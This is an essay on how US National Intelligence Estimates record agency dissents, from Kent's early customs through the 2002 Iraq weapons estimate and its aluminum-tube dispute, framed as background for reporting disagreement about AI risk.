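# Dissents and alternative views in US national intelligence estimates, and what they suggest for reporting disagreement about AI risk

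## What a national intelligence estimate is and how it is written

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a national security question. The Director of National Intelligence issues it to the president, senior officials and Congress. The agencies often disagree about what the evidence shows, and an agency that cannot accept a judgment in the main text may include its own view in the same document, under its own name. This is called a dissent. Intelligence officers also call it a footnote, because dissents used to be printed at the bottom of the page.

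People who report to governments on the risks of artificial intelligence have a similar problem, because their experts disagree and officials want one document. US intelligence agencies have worked on this problem since 1950. They produced more than 1,500 estimates in the first 23 years, and later at least one notorious failure, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

### What an estimate is for

General Walter Bedell Smith, who became Director of Central Intelligence in October 1950, started the series and chose the word "estimate" over "report" or "study". A report can be limited to what the agencies know, but analysts writing an estimate must also judge what is probably true, or likely to happen, where nobody can know. *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, quotes a participant in the process who calls estimates "considered judgments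 as to the likely course of events" and says they are not predictions. An estimate sometimes includes more than one possible outcome.

Estimates cover foreign developments and do not compare foreign forces or plans with American ones, which can badly mislead readers. In late 1990 the agencies judged, in papers that were not NIEs but had the same limit, that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators, including the chairmen of the intelligence and armed services committees, voted against the war largely because of this judgment. The ground war ended in days. A former staffer later complained that nobody had given the intelligence committee any information about American capabilities, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft.

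Senior civilian and military officials, Congress, or the council of analysts that manages the drafting can request an estimate. Under President Eisenhower, perhaps four in five estimates were for the staff who prepared policy papers for the National Security Council. That staff set the deadlines so that each estimate would be ready when the staff began its deliberations. Congress requests estimates less often. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and Congress required a later one on Iran in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2007.

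On the surface, the President's Daily Brief is the intelligence product most like an estimate. It gives the president the most important intelligence of the day, and its items have to be timely. An estimate answers one question at length, after the agencies have argued over the wording, and it commits the director to the answer. The agencies took four weeks to produce the Iraq estimate, which was considered a rush.

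### The bodies involved

The US intelligence community consists of eighteen agencies, including the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes imagery) and the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR).

Until 2005 the Director of Central Intelligence both headed the intelligence community and ran the CIA. Congress separated the two jobs after the commission on the September 11, 2001 attacks found too little coordination among the agencies. A Director of National Intelligence now oversees all the agencies, and a separate director runs the CIA.

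The National Intelligence Council manages the drafting. Its members are senior analysts and outside experts whom the director appoints without Senate confirmation. Most are National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. There were 14 such posts in 2011, including one for science and technology and one for cyber issues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011). Smith had originally entrusted estimates to a Board of National Estimates, a small group of well-paid generalists with no administrative duties, who spent their days reading intelligence and arguing over drafts. William Colby, a later director, abolished the board in 1973, complaining of an "ivory-tower mentality", and appointed specialists in its place. These specialists became the Council in 1979, and the 2004 reform moved it to the new director's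 office.

The heads of the agencies form a board, chaired by the director, that considers the finished text. The board has existed under various names since 1946.

At the end of 2026 the Council is badly depleted. The director can remove its members at will, and in 2025 the director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the acting chair and the vice chair weeks after the Council had issued an assessment that undercut President Trump's legal rationale for deporting alleged Venezuelan gang members, according to The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report*. By July 2026 about 20 people had left the Council or lost their places on it, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) calls this a "whole-scale hollowing out". Jay Clayton, who became director in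 August, reportedly wants to return his office to its "traditional" functions (Palmer, *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, 2026). By November he was asking some of its former employees to come back, according to an NBC News report cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). The Council's legal existence looks more secure. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists several intelligence councils and offices for abolition, but not the National Intelligence Council.

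### From terms of reference to distribution

Work begins with the terms of reference, a paper that defines the main issues and assigns the drafting. The Council circulates it to the agencies concerned. An agency that thinks the question is badly framed has its best chance to object at this stage, before anyone has written an answer.

One or more analysts from the director's office or an agency then write a draft. They have usually written on the subject before. A group of senior intelligence officials who reviewed the Iraq work in 2004 said that preparing an estimate consists mainly of "compiling judgments from previous products and debating points of disagreement", which suggests that the new element in an estimate is largely the debate.

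The analysts grade their judgments in two ways. Likelihood is how probable they think an event or state of affairs is. Confidence, which they state as low, moderate or high, is how well the evidence and reasoning support the judgment. In 2007, for example, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option to develop such weapons. Neither phrase stands for a percentage. Because readers easily confuse the two scales, the Council began printing a box in every estimate after the Iraq failure to explain the difference.

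Once the Council has reviewed the draft, it sends the text to the agencies, and their representatives meet to go through it line by line. Before 1950 most of this happened on paper. The drafting office sent out a text, collected written comments, adopted those it thought well founded, ignored the rest, and circulated the result for agreement or dissent. Ludwell Montague, whom Smith put in charge of the first estimates, insisted that representatives of the State Department and the three military services meet in person instead. He brought six estimates to the agency heads in about four weeks, with far more cooperation than the old method had produced, and the meetings became permanent.

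The representatives settle the disagreements they can. When they can't settle one, they draft a dissent, which is tentative because the text still has to go to the heads of their agencies. This extra step filters out some quibbling. Agency heads did not personally review the papers that preceded the NIE, and those papers included some petty dissents from individual analysts.

The agency heads and the director then consider the estimate together. Since the Iraq failure, the heads of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and INR have also each had to submit a formal assessment at this stage. It covers the strengths, weaknesses and overall credibility of the sources that their agency contributed to the critical judgments.

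After approval, the estimate goes to the president, senior officials and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress. It opens with a summary called the Key Judgments, which is often the only part a senior reader sees. Most estimates stay secret, though the director sometimes releases an unclassified version of the summary, as with the 2007 estimate on Iran.

The 2004 review concluded that, with few exceptions, estimates had not carried much weight in policy deliberations, and that their customers had often used them to promote their own agendas. Tom Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes a more recent Council report, which may not have been an NIE. In it, the Council judged that even a large-scale American assault was unlikely to oust Iran's military and clerical establishment. The administration declined to say whether anyone had briefed President Trump on the report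 before the 2026 attack.

John McLaughlin, who ran the estimates process as deputy director, also criticized the negotiation, telling the staff of the September 11 commission that estimates take a great deal of time and that bargaining waters down their judgments. The Congressional Research Service sees more value in the negotiation because analysts have to confront and describe their differences. Both can be right. Representatives who cannot agree can choose wording vague enough for everyone to sign, which hides the dispute from readers, or one side can keep its clear sentence while the other writes a dissent. The rules on who owns the text make the second option possible.

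### Whose estimate it is, and the duty to include other views

The director alone is responsible for the estimate. Smith established this on October 20, 1950, at his first full meeting with the agency heads, by reading them a memorandum on the subject. An early draft had based final approval of an estimate on the "collective responsibility" of the agencies' highest officials. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, pointed out that the responsibility was the director's alone, and the phrase was changed to "collective judgment". Houston's reading followed from Congress's intent in 1947. Investigators of the attack on Pearl Harbor had found that various parts of the government held most of the information that would have given warning, but that nobody had put it together. Congress had heard proposals to give that task to a board or committee, but chose to make one person responsible for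 it.

The agency heads therefore cannot outvote the director, even when most of them agree with each other, or adopt a text they prefer and leave the director to dissent from it. An agency head who remains unpersuaded can concur anyway or dissent, since the director cannot force agreement, and any dissent goes into the director's own document. The director is not bound by the views of the CIA's analysts either, and the estimates did not necessarily reflect those views even in the decades when the director also ran the CIA.

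Because the director owns the estimate, the main text can be definite while disagreement remains visible. If the agencies decided by majority vote, the losing side would have no natural place in the text. If they had to agree unanimously, each agency would have a veto, and only sentences that no agency objected to would survive. But under the director's ownership, readers cannot assume that most agencies support a judgment in the main text, and a director with poor judgment, or under political pressure, can put a weak view there.

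Dissent was thus a working practice, which executive directives had required since 1946, long before Congress wrote it into law. The Council had no basis in statute until 1992. The law's current requirement is easy to get wrong because two wordings are in circulation. The Congressional Research Service published both within eight days in December 2011. Its guide to estimates quoted the National Security Act as requiring alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", while its report on the Council quoted the requirement without that condition.

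The second wording is in force. The U.S. Code's *National Intelligence Council* section requires the Council to produce estimates "including alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", with no qualifier after that phrase. Congress adopted this text in the intelligence reform act of December 2004. It took effect on April 21, 2005, and the Code lists no amendment since. The conditional wording most probably comes from the 1992 law and remained in a citation after that law was superseded.

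Until 2005 the Council could lawfully leave a disagreement out of an estimate, and now it cannot. The change probably made less difference in practice than in law, since the Iraq estimate of 2002 already contained several dissents. The same section of the Code also defines an estimate as setting forth the judgment of the intelligence community "as a whole", yet it requires the Council to include the views of agencies that do not share that judgment. These provisions are consistent only if "as a whole" means that all the agencies concerned took part in the process, not that they all agreed on the result. The statute does not specify where in the document an alternative view must appear, how long it may be, or who decides whether a disagreement is serious enough to include. The agencies settle those points by custom and internal directive.

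## The right to dissent and the rules for using it

Most of the customs that govern dissent are older than the statute. Sherman Kent wrote them down after he retired, in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976), which mostly covers 1950 to 1967. Kent, a historian, had spent about 15 years as head of the office that drafted the estimates, so he knew the process well. He was not neutral, though, because the dissenters he describes were rejecting text that he and his colleagues had written. He concedes that his side could be wrong, but adds that it always thought it had the better case.

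### What counts as a dissent

A dissent carries the agency's name and is attached to a particular judgment. A 1953 directive let any agency dissent from "any feature of an estimate", provided that the dissent identified the agency and stated its position.

Naming the dissenting agency helps the reader judge whether it knows the subject and whether it has something to gain. Tying the dissent to a particular judgment shows how far the disagreement extends. If Air Force intelligence dissents only from a forecast of Soviet bomber production, the reader can assume that it accepts, or at least tolerates, the rest of the paper.

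A dissent records an agency's position, which the person who argued for it may not share. An analyst who thinks an estimate is wrong has no right to say so in it, and must first persuade his or her agency. Kent also describes representatives who came to drafting meetings to argue for the view of a powerful office in their agency, such as a political desk in the State Department, whether or not they shared it. When the chairman had heard enough, he offered the representative a dissent, and sometimes a joke medal for fighting so hard for a colleague's opinion.

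Tentative dissents from those meetings were called "reservations". The head of the agency could turn a reservation into a dissent, join another agency with a similar view, or try one last time to persuade the director to soften the wording. If the head dropped the reservation, readers of the estimate never learned of it.

The phrase "most agencies believe" is less informative than a dissent, because readers learn that there is disagreement but not who disagrees or what they believe instead. In the early 1950s, some representatives wanted the majority to decide the text of an estimate. When perhaps three agencies agreed against the Board of National Estimates, they would claim that theirs was the majority view and that the Board's should be moved to a footnote. The Board refused because it spoke for the director.

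### Where the right came from

A directive dated February 8, 1946, first established the right to dissent by requiring intelligence reports to "note any substantial dissent by a participating intelligence agency". In December 1947 the National Security Council ruled that intelligence sent to the president must either have the agencies' official concurrence or carry "an agreed statement of substantial dissent".

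The word "agreed" implies that the two sides had to settle the wording of the objection together. Kent writes that later versions of the directive omitted the word, but one of his footnotes lists revisions up to September 1958 that repeated the 1947 wording. The 1964 revision, which he quotes, omits it. The word probably stayed on paper for years after people stopped following it, since the director's own 1953 directive called only for the dissenter's position.

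Kent and some of his colleagues regretted the freedom this gave dissenters. They thought a dissent should define the difference of opinion as precisely as possible, which gave both sides an interest in making both texts clear. Their worry is reasonable, because if the main text is about what the Soviet Union will build and the dissent is about what it could build, the reader can't tell whether the agencies disagree. But a rule that both sides must agree on the wording also lets the director's staff bargain over an objection to their own work.

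Another directive, from 1948, listed the grounds on which an agency should decide whether to concur, concur with comment, or dissent. They were factual errors, the validity of the conclusions, the omission of relevant considerations, and "matters of emphasis which produce misleading implications". The last ground was broad enough that an agency could accept every sentence in a paper and still object to the impression it left.

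The directives also settled who could dissent. After the Defense Intelligence Agency was created in 1961, the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force lost their formal seats on the board of agency heads, but a 1964 compromise let them keep the right to dissent. Kent was pleased, even though their footnotes had caused him trouble. He had feared that everything from the Pentagon would reach him through "a single pipeline". He also thought a chief who could dissent in a footnote had less reason to take his case privately to the White House.

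Kent gives an example of how to handle such a private appeal. During a briefing on Soviet military strength, a senior Air Force officer interrupted to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with one of the findings. Eisenhower asked whether the officer's view appeared in a footnote. It did not, and Allen Dulles, the director, had never heard it. Eisenhower had Dulles withdraw the estimate and take it through the agencies again. Nobody else supported the officer's view, and it became an Air Force footnote.

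At first a dissent gave only the title of the official who made it. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, read some dissents by military intelligence chiefs and asked the director, Admiral William Raborn, "Who is this nameless dissenter?" In response, Raborn had the estimates print the dissenter's name as well as the title, starting that November, and list on the back of the cover the board members who concurred.

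### What a dissenter could write

A dissenter could write almost anything, at almost any length. One director said even the Lord's Prayer would be acceptable. Kent gives three limits, all of which developed through practice.

The first concerned space at the front of the estimate. One agency had written a footnote of several hundred words to a passage in a paper on the Soviet military, and wanted the whole footnote repeated under the matching conclusion in the summary, where busy readers would see it. The chairman objected that the footnote might be as long as all the conclusions together. He persuaded the agency to print a shorter version there and refer readers to the full argument in the body, and this became a precedent of sorts.

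The second limit was that an agency could not use a footnote to point out that it had once dissented alone in favor of a view the others had since adopted. This kept the tone civil, but it also withheld information that would help a reader choose between the main text and a dissent, namely which agency had been right the last time they disagreed on the subject.

Dissenters were also discouraged from questioning the sanity or morals of the people who supported the text. Dulles told one dissenter that he would have to answer such a footnote with one of his own, which would invite another, so they had better not start. Dissenters soon found that they could still be quite harsh if they began the sentence with "It is the opinion of" and their own title.

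### When the director stood alone

The director could not dissent, because the estimate was his. General Smith once told the agency heads that he had no desire to publish an estimate from which all of them dissented, but that he was willing to, and that a good estimate might some day require it.

Dulles came close to that position in February 1956. A draft estimate predicted very strong and united Arab opposition if the United States sent Israel any arms at all, and all the agency heads agreed. Dulles accepted this for a large shipment, but he thought a moderate one, made up largely of defensive weapons, had an even chance of avoiding the most serious consequences. Nobody would join him. He could have kept his own view as the text and put the other agencies' view in footnotes, but he invited them to state it in paragraph 5, which begins "The majority of the members" of the board "believe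 that". His own view followed in paragraph 6, which begins "The Director of Central Intelligence believes that". The United States sent no arms at the time, so neither prediction was tested.

This was a good solution because readers got two equally prominent views, knew who held each, and could see that the dispute was about the size and type of the shipment. It was also an exception to the usual rule, and it depended on a director who was willing to show in print that he was alone in his view.

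Some directors who disagreed with an estimate kept their view out of it. In September 1962 the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba, but John McCone, then director, disagreed. According to Price (1980), in *The DCI's Role in Producing Strategic Intelligence Estimates*, Kent told McCone that he could change the estimate, but McCone left it unchanged and gave President Kennedy his own view directly. William Casey, director in the 1980s, did something similar more than once, according to his deputy Robert Gates, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes. This may have served the president well, but other readers of the estimate had no way of knowing that the director disagreed with it. In the 1970s William Colby and Stansfield Turner came closer to Dulles's solution. Price reports that when they disagreed with an estimate, they sometimes added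 their own opinion to it as a separate statement.

The director who issued the estimates also headed the CIA, so for a long time the agency had no footnote of its own. In 1963 the director, McCone, sided with the Army against his own analysts on whether new Soviet installations were the start of a missile defense, and the Army's view became the main text. The Navy and the State Department put the opposing view in footnotes, but CIA analysts told Price that the "specificity" of their own argument was lost. Kent thought that a CIA dissent from the director's estimate belonged in "the land of Oz". In 1974, after Kent had left, the CIA's deputy director filed such a dissent, and the director accepted it.

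### When an agency rejected the whole paper

Agencies usually dissented from a passage, but Kent remembered two surprise dissents from entire estimates and described one in detail. In April 1962 the agency heads met to approve a paper on the consequences of certain American actions in Laos. Roger Hilsman, the head of INR, suggested withdrawing it because he had heard Kennedy say something at the White House that, as Hilsman understood it, made the estimate irrelevant and perhaps offensive to the president. General Carter, who was chairing, refused, and Hilsman said he would get a presidential order. Carter told him he could dissent from the whole paper, but the meeting would go on.

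Hilsman chose to dissent. The cover recorded the board's concurrence with the exception of INR, a footnote to the statement of the problem recorded his dissent from "this entire estimate", and his reasons filled almost 1,000 words at the end. The right to dissent let Carter refuse Hilsman a veto without silencing him. But a dissent from an entire estimate is less useful than a dissent from one judgment, because readers have to work out from the reasons which parts of the estimate would change if the dissenter were right.

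### Why agencies dissented

Kent believed that without dissents the director would have had to settle for platitudes or force his view on the agencies until they rebelled. Even with dissents, the chairman usually had to soften some of the draft's clearer sentences while isolating one real disagreement, to keep other agencies from dissenting too.

Kent was less admiring of many of the dissents themselves. Some were honest guesses about questions that nobody could answer. Others seemed to come straight from "that year's budget of the dissenting service". When the Air Force wanted money for a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviets were unenthusiastic about building one. In the late 1950s, while asking for many more bombers of its own, it predicted a much larger Soviet heavy bomber force than the one forecast in the main text.

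The Navy, which was responsible for stopping boats that carried supplies down the coast of Vietnam, defended its record by dissenting from any hint that some were getting through. The Army dissented from a judgment that the Soviets probably would not fight an indecisive conventional war without using nuclear weapons. If every such war turned nuclear, there would be little need for a large army. INR sometimes defended State Department policy, since it had instructions to consult the policy desks about drafts.

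Kent admits that it may be unfair to attribute dissents to budget interests. Army officers had spent their careers equating the strength of the Army with the safety of the country, so they could hold the Army's view sincerely. Kent gives no comparable list of reasons why the CIA might have favored its own text. Price reports that critics accused CIA analysts of a "liberal bias" that led them to underestimate Soviet goals.

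Interagency debate removed some of the weaker arguments before publication. Kent often saw a representative arrive with a far-fetched case and drop it once the others had examined the evidence. The military agencies later added a board where they compared their positions before the agency heads met, partly to guard against special pleading by any one service (Ford 1993, *Estimative Intelligence*). The board did not try to produce a single military view.

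Agencies also dissented for reasons other than self-interest. In 1969 a draft estimate on Soviet strategic forces included a paragraph that called it highly unlikely that the Soviets would seek a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used. An assistant to Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, complained that this contradicted Laird's public position, and Richard Helms, the director, deleted the paragraph. Price reports that the State Department's representative put it back as a dissent, which kept the judgment in the estimate despite the complaint from Laird's office.

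### From the footnote to the main text

Price studied the annual estimates of Soviet strategic forces through more than 50 interviews, mostly with officials. These estimates were the most disputed in the series, so they are a poor guide to how often agencies dissented in general, but they show what happens when dissents accumulate.

Footnotes worked well for disputes about numbers because a reader could see the whole disagreement at a glance. The main text of the 1960 estimate predicted that the Soviets would have 400 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963. In footnotes, the Army and Navy predicted 200 and the Air Force predicted 700. But by the mid-1960s, some estimates had footnotes on most of their pages. The dissents in the 1965 paper were reportedly longer than the text, and the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented from a footnote by the three military services. Henry Kissinger, President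 Nixon's national security adviser, complained that the 1968 paper made little sense because its bland text was "taken back" in the footnotes.

In early 1970 Kissinger asked Helms to have the main text explain alternative views more fully, with the evidence for them and the reasons for rejecting them. The next estimate put a few such views up front, but it still had a page-long footnote and ran to more than 100 pages, over twice the length of earlier ones. James Schlesinger, director for a few months in 1973, wanted alternative positions presented even if the drafters "had to cut the page in two". By 1976 an estimate might give the majority view in a paragraph of ordinary type, then another view in a paragraph of italics. Footnotes remained for smaller or individual objections.

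Turner, who became director in 1977, almost eliminated footnotes and instead ran the competing positions side by side through the estimate, paragraph by paragraph. For example, the CIA and the Air Force differed by at least 1,000 miles on the range of the Soviet Backfire bomber. Both had commissioned technical studies, the evidence on each side seemed adequate, and Turner printed both views.

But Turner also wanted fewer alternatives. He told his staff to consider all views and narrow them down to a few, and he expected the Pentagon to drop its less important objections. In another estimate, on how the Soviets might interpret American behavior in a conflict, he reviewed the evidence and chose the CIA's view, and the alternative disappeared from the estimate. A footnote is easy to overlook, but it takes up little space, so a director has little reason to refuse one. Room in the main text is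 limited, and whoever allocates it can decide which disagreements the reader sees.

By 1993, according to Ford, it was normal procedure for an agency head to record a dissent, alone or with others, and put alternative text in the body of the estimate. Yet complaints about how estimates presented dissents returned after the 2002 estimate on Iraq, in which INR was the best-known dissenter. Government Executive's *Thomas Fingar* (2005) reported that dissents had been "downplayed or relegated to footnotes" in the past, and that managers were now said to be encouraging multiple points of view. Fingar had led INR before he took charge of the National Intelligence Council.

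At a 2006 briefing, Fingar said that one achievement of the new director's office in its first year was including dissents in analyses sent to decision-makers. He said this would show that his office was not trying to push analysts toward "any particular position". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Office Gives Dissenters Their Due* described the practice as "more routine". Fingar was assessing his own reform, and much of it revived what directors had tried in the 1970s. The earlier changes may never have spread far beyond the Soviet estimates, or they may have worn off.

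### The stigma of dissent

Robert Carlin, a CIA analyst who later headed INR's Northeast Asia division from 1989 to 2002, doubted that rules about format would change much. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, he compares footnotes to "unpleasant noises at a banquet", which nobody objects to openly but which are a sign of bad manners. An agency "takes" a footnote, usually with exasperation after a long argument, and others may then quietly "join" it.

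By Carlin's account, analysts rarely agree on anything, so one would expect many more dissents than there are. Analysts don't mind threatening to dissent in a footnote, but their superiors often lose their nerve. They wonder whether the point is worth the fuss and whether they want to be seen opposing the whole community. So they "sit tight, stay silent and hope that INR will voice the dissent", and few join INR when it does.

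Carlin also hints that drafters sometimes changed the main text after an agency had written its dissent, so that the footnote looked pointless and had to be removed even though the dispute remained. Although Kent's dissenters could write at almost any length, Carlin says that lack of space reduced many footnotes to a bare statement that the evidence was insufficient. He thinks a series of such footnotes looks like whining, though a single one can look dignified.

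Carlin is writing humorously about his former employer, and he offers no figures. But if he is even roughly right, a dissent with one agency's name on it can understate how many agencies had doubts, because an agency that did not dissent may have had doubts and left the objection to INR. A dissent can also overstate how strongly an agency's analysts felt if their representative argued it out of duty.

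Carlin writes that INR probably takes more footnotes in proportion to its output than any other intelligence agency in the world, but there appears to be no published count of how many estimates carried dissents or how often each agency dissented. Abbot Smith (1969), in *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, wrote that "many" of the estimates since 1950 had at least one footnote of dissent, but gave no number. Outsiders would struggle to count recent dissents because most recent estimates are still classified, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* explains. Without a count, nobody outside the agencies can check whether dissents became more routine after 2005, or whether INR dissents as often as its reputation suggests.

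## Who disagreed about what in the 2002 Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as Congress debated a war with Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of the country's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which US intelligence agencies had never produced. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had missiles that exceeded UN range limits, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed to explain what had gone wrong, found in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) that the missile judgment was almost the only correct one.

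Three agencies dissented in the Key Judgments. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) rejected a conclusion, the Department of Energy rejected one of the reasons given for that conclusion, and Air Force intelligence rejected a claim about the purpose of Iraq's drones.

### The three dissents

Most agencies believed Iraq had started to rebuild ("reconstitute") its nuclear weapons program around the time UN inspectors left in December 1998. The head of INR disagreed, in two paragraphs at the end of the Key Judgments. He accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire the relevant capabilities. But he did not think the activities the agencies had detected added up to "a compelling case" for a comprehensive program. He wrote that Iraq might have one, but that the evidence was inadequate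 to support that judgment.

INR also declined to say when Iraq might have a nuclear weapon. The majority expected one between 2007 and 2009, or within months to a year if Iraq could buy enough fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Rather than offer a later date, INR refused to project a timeline for "activities it does not now see happening". That makes sense, because forecasting when a project will finish requires believing that it has begun.

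The majority's timeline was hard to follow. The agencies thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make its own fissile material, yet their forecast of 2007 to 2009 was nine to eleven years after 1998. The National Intelligence Officer in charge later explained that Iraq had only been putting the program back together in 1999, and that the five to seven years were counted from 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), which records this explanation, calls the estimate's treatment of timing "unclear and confusing".

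The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories employ the government's main nuclear experts, got one sentence in parentheses. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, but thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not part of it. The tubes were the majority's main evidence. This was a partial dissent, in which an agency accepts a conclusion but disputes one step of the reasoning, or disputes only one part of the conclusion. Energy had taken the same position in its September 13 intelligence note, *Iraq* (2002). Energy and INR both explained their reasons at greater length later in the estimate.

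The Air Force dissented on drones. The majority judged that Iraq was developing a drone "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". The Air Force's intelligence chief did not agree that Iraq's drones were mainly for chemical or biological attack. He thought the new drone's small size strongly suggested reconnaissance, although he conceded that it could also carry such agents. The WMD Commission later listed the majority's view of the drones among the assessments that were "all wrong".

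The Air Force and the majority agreed on what the drone could do but disagreed about why Iraq wanted it. The agencies also disagreed about why Iraq wanted the tubes, though they all agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges out of them.

### What a centrifuge needs and what a rocket needs

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. Each tube was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN resolutions prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes because they could have nuclear uses. In June 2001 foreign authorities seized a shipment of about 2,000.

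One type of nuclear bomb needs uranium with a high proportion of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning a uranium gas inside a tube called a rotor. The molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and move toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the center a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes it through thousands of them, connected in a cascade.

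A rotor therefore has to be strong enough to survive years of spinning, at about 90,000 revolutions per minute for a tube of this size. Its wall should be thin, about 1 mm in the metal rotors of high-speed machines, because a heavier rotor stores more energy and is harder to support. It should also be wide enough to process a useful amount of gas, and it has to be almost perfectly balanced or it will shake itself apart.

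A small rocket needs a tube that holds its propellant and withstands the pressure when the propellant burns. The tube should be light and cheap, and the rocket has to fit its launcher. More precise tubes make rockets fly more consistently, but a rocket tolerates much larger errors than a centrifuge.

### Why the CIA said centrifuges

The CIA published its first assessment on April 10, 2001, based largely on the work of one centrifuge analyst. Over the following months, it argued that the tubes' alloy was strong enough for rotors and that their tolerances, the permitted deviations from the specified measurements, were far tighter than any conventional weapon required. By the time of the estimate, it also cited Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube, its use of intermediaries to hide its role, reports that Saddam was following the purchase himself, and a test in which a contractor spun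 a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute.

The CIA compared the tubes with two early centrifuges, one designed by Jesse Beams during the Manhattan Project and the other by Gernot Zippe in the 1950s. Both were poor choices for a weapons program, and Iraq had worked on a much better machine before the 1991 Gulf War, but with German engineers. The CIA's analysts reasoned that without such help Iraq would build what it could, and the only centrifuges it had built largely on its own had thick aluminum rotors. This was a reasonable explanation of why Iraq might buy second-rate rotors.

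The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional ground weapons, judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets because the walls were too thick and the tolerances were tighter than those of any American or Russian rocket it knew of. This made the CIA's analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges, the obvious use once rockets were ruled out.

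### Why the Energy Department said rockets

Energy published its first response a day after the CIA's assessment. It considered a centrifuge possible but some other use more likely, and within a month it had identified a specific one. Iraq made an 81 mm rocket, the Nasser 81, by copying an Italian rocket called the Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had shown inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more than 66,000 tubes that it said were for this rocket. The Senate committee compiled the measurements:

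| Tube | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 74.4 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm |
| Beams centrifuge rotor | about 900 mm | 69.85 mm | 76.2 mm | 3.175 mm |
| Closest Zippe rotor | 332 mm | 74.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 1 mm |
| Iraq's own early centrifuge rotor | 651 mm | 84 mm | 96 mm | 6 mm |

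The tubes matched the rocket exactly. They resembled the Beams rotor in length and wall thickness and the Zippe rotor in inner diameter, but matched neither design. When Energy's analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be using, the CIA's analyst said that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate. The CIA's table, which the estimate reproduced, left out the rocket tubes and listed the Zippe rotor's wall as 2.8 mm thick. Energy's analysts asked Zippe, who said his rotor walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

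Energy also had engineering objections to using the tubes in centrifuges. One Energy analyst's first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes." The tubes were about half as wide as the machine Iraq had tested in 1990, and their walls were three times too thick. Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, and only Russia and Urenco, a European consortium, were known to operate even 10,000. Nobody had ever enriched uranium in a cascade of Beams machines. There was also no sign that Iraq was buying the end caps, bearings and other parts that tens of thousands of centrifuges would require.

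The tight tolerances were the best evidence against rockets, but Energy pointed out that they were still two to five times too loose for an aluminum rotor. To make good rotors, Iraq would also have had to cut the walls to about a third of their thickness, so it had little reason to pay for precise walls. Energy thought it more likely that inexperienced engineers were copying a foreign rocket and had specified more precision than they needed. American rocket designers later told the Senate committee that this was a common mistake.

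The CIA's other arguments were weaker. The report of Saddam's interest came from a single foreign source, and CIA officers at the same meeting remembered the conversation differently. Iraq used front companies even for ordinary goods it could import legally. An American manufacturer quoted Energy $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances, more than Iraq was offering to pay.

The Army center's mistake is more surprising, because rockets were its specialty. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. Energy had published them in a paper in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received it. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. But the CIA's centrifuge analyst told the Senate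 committee that he had twice asked a foreign government for the data without success. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA and the Army center called this a cover story. The commission objected that analysts who reasoned this way could hardly ever discover they were wrong.

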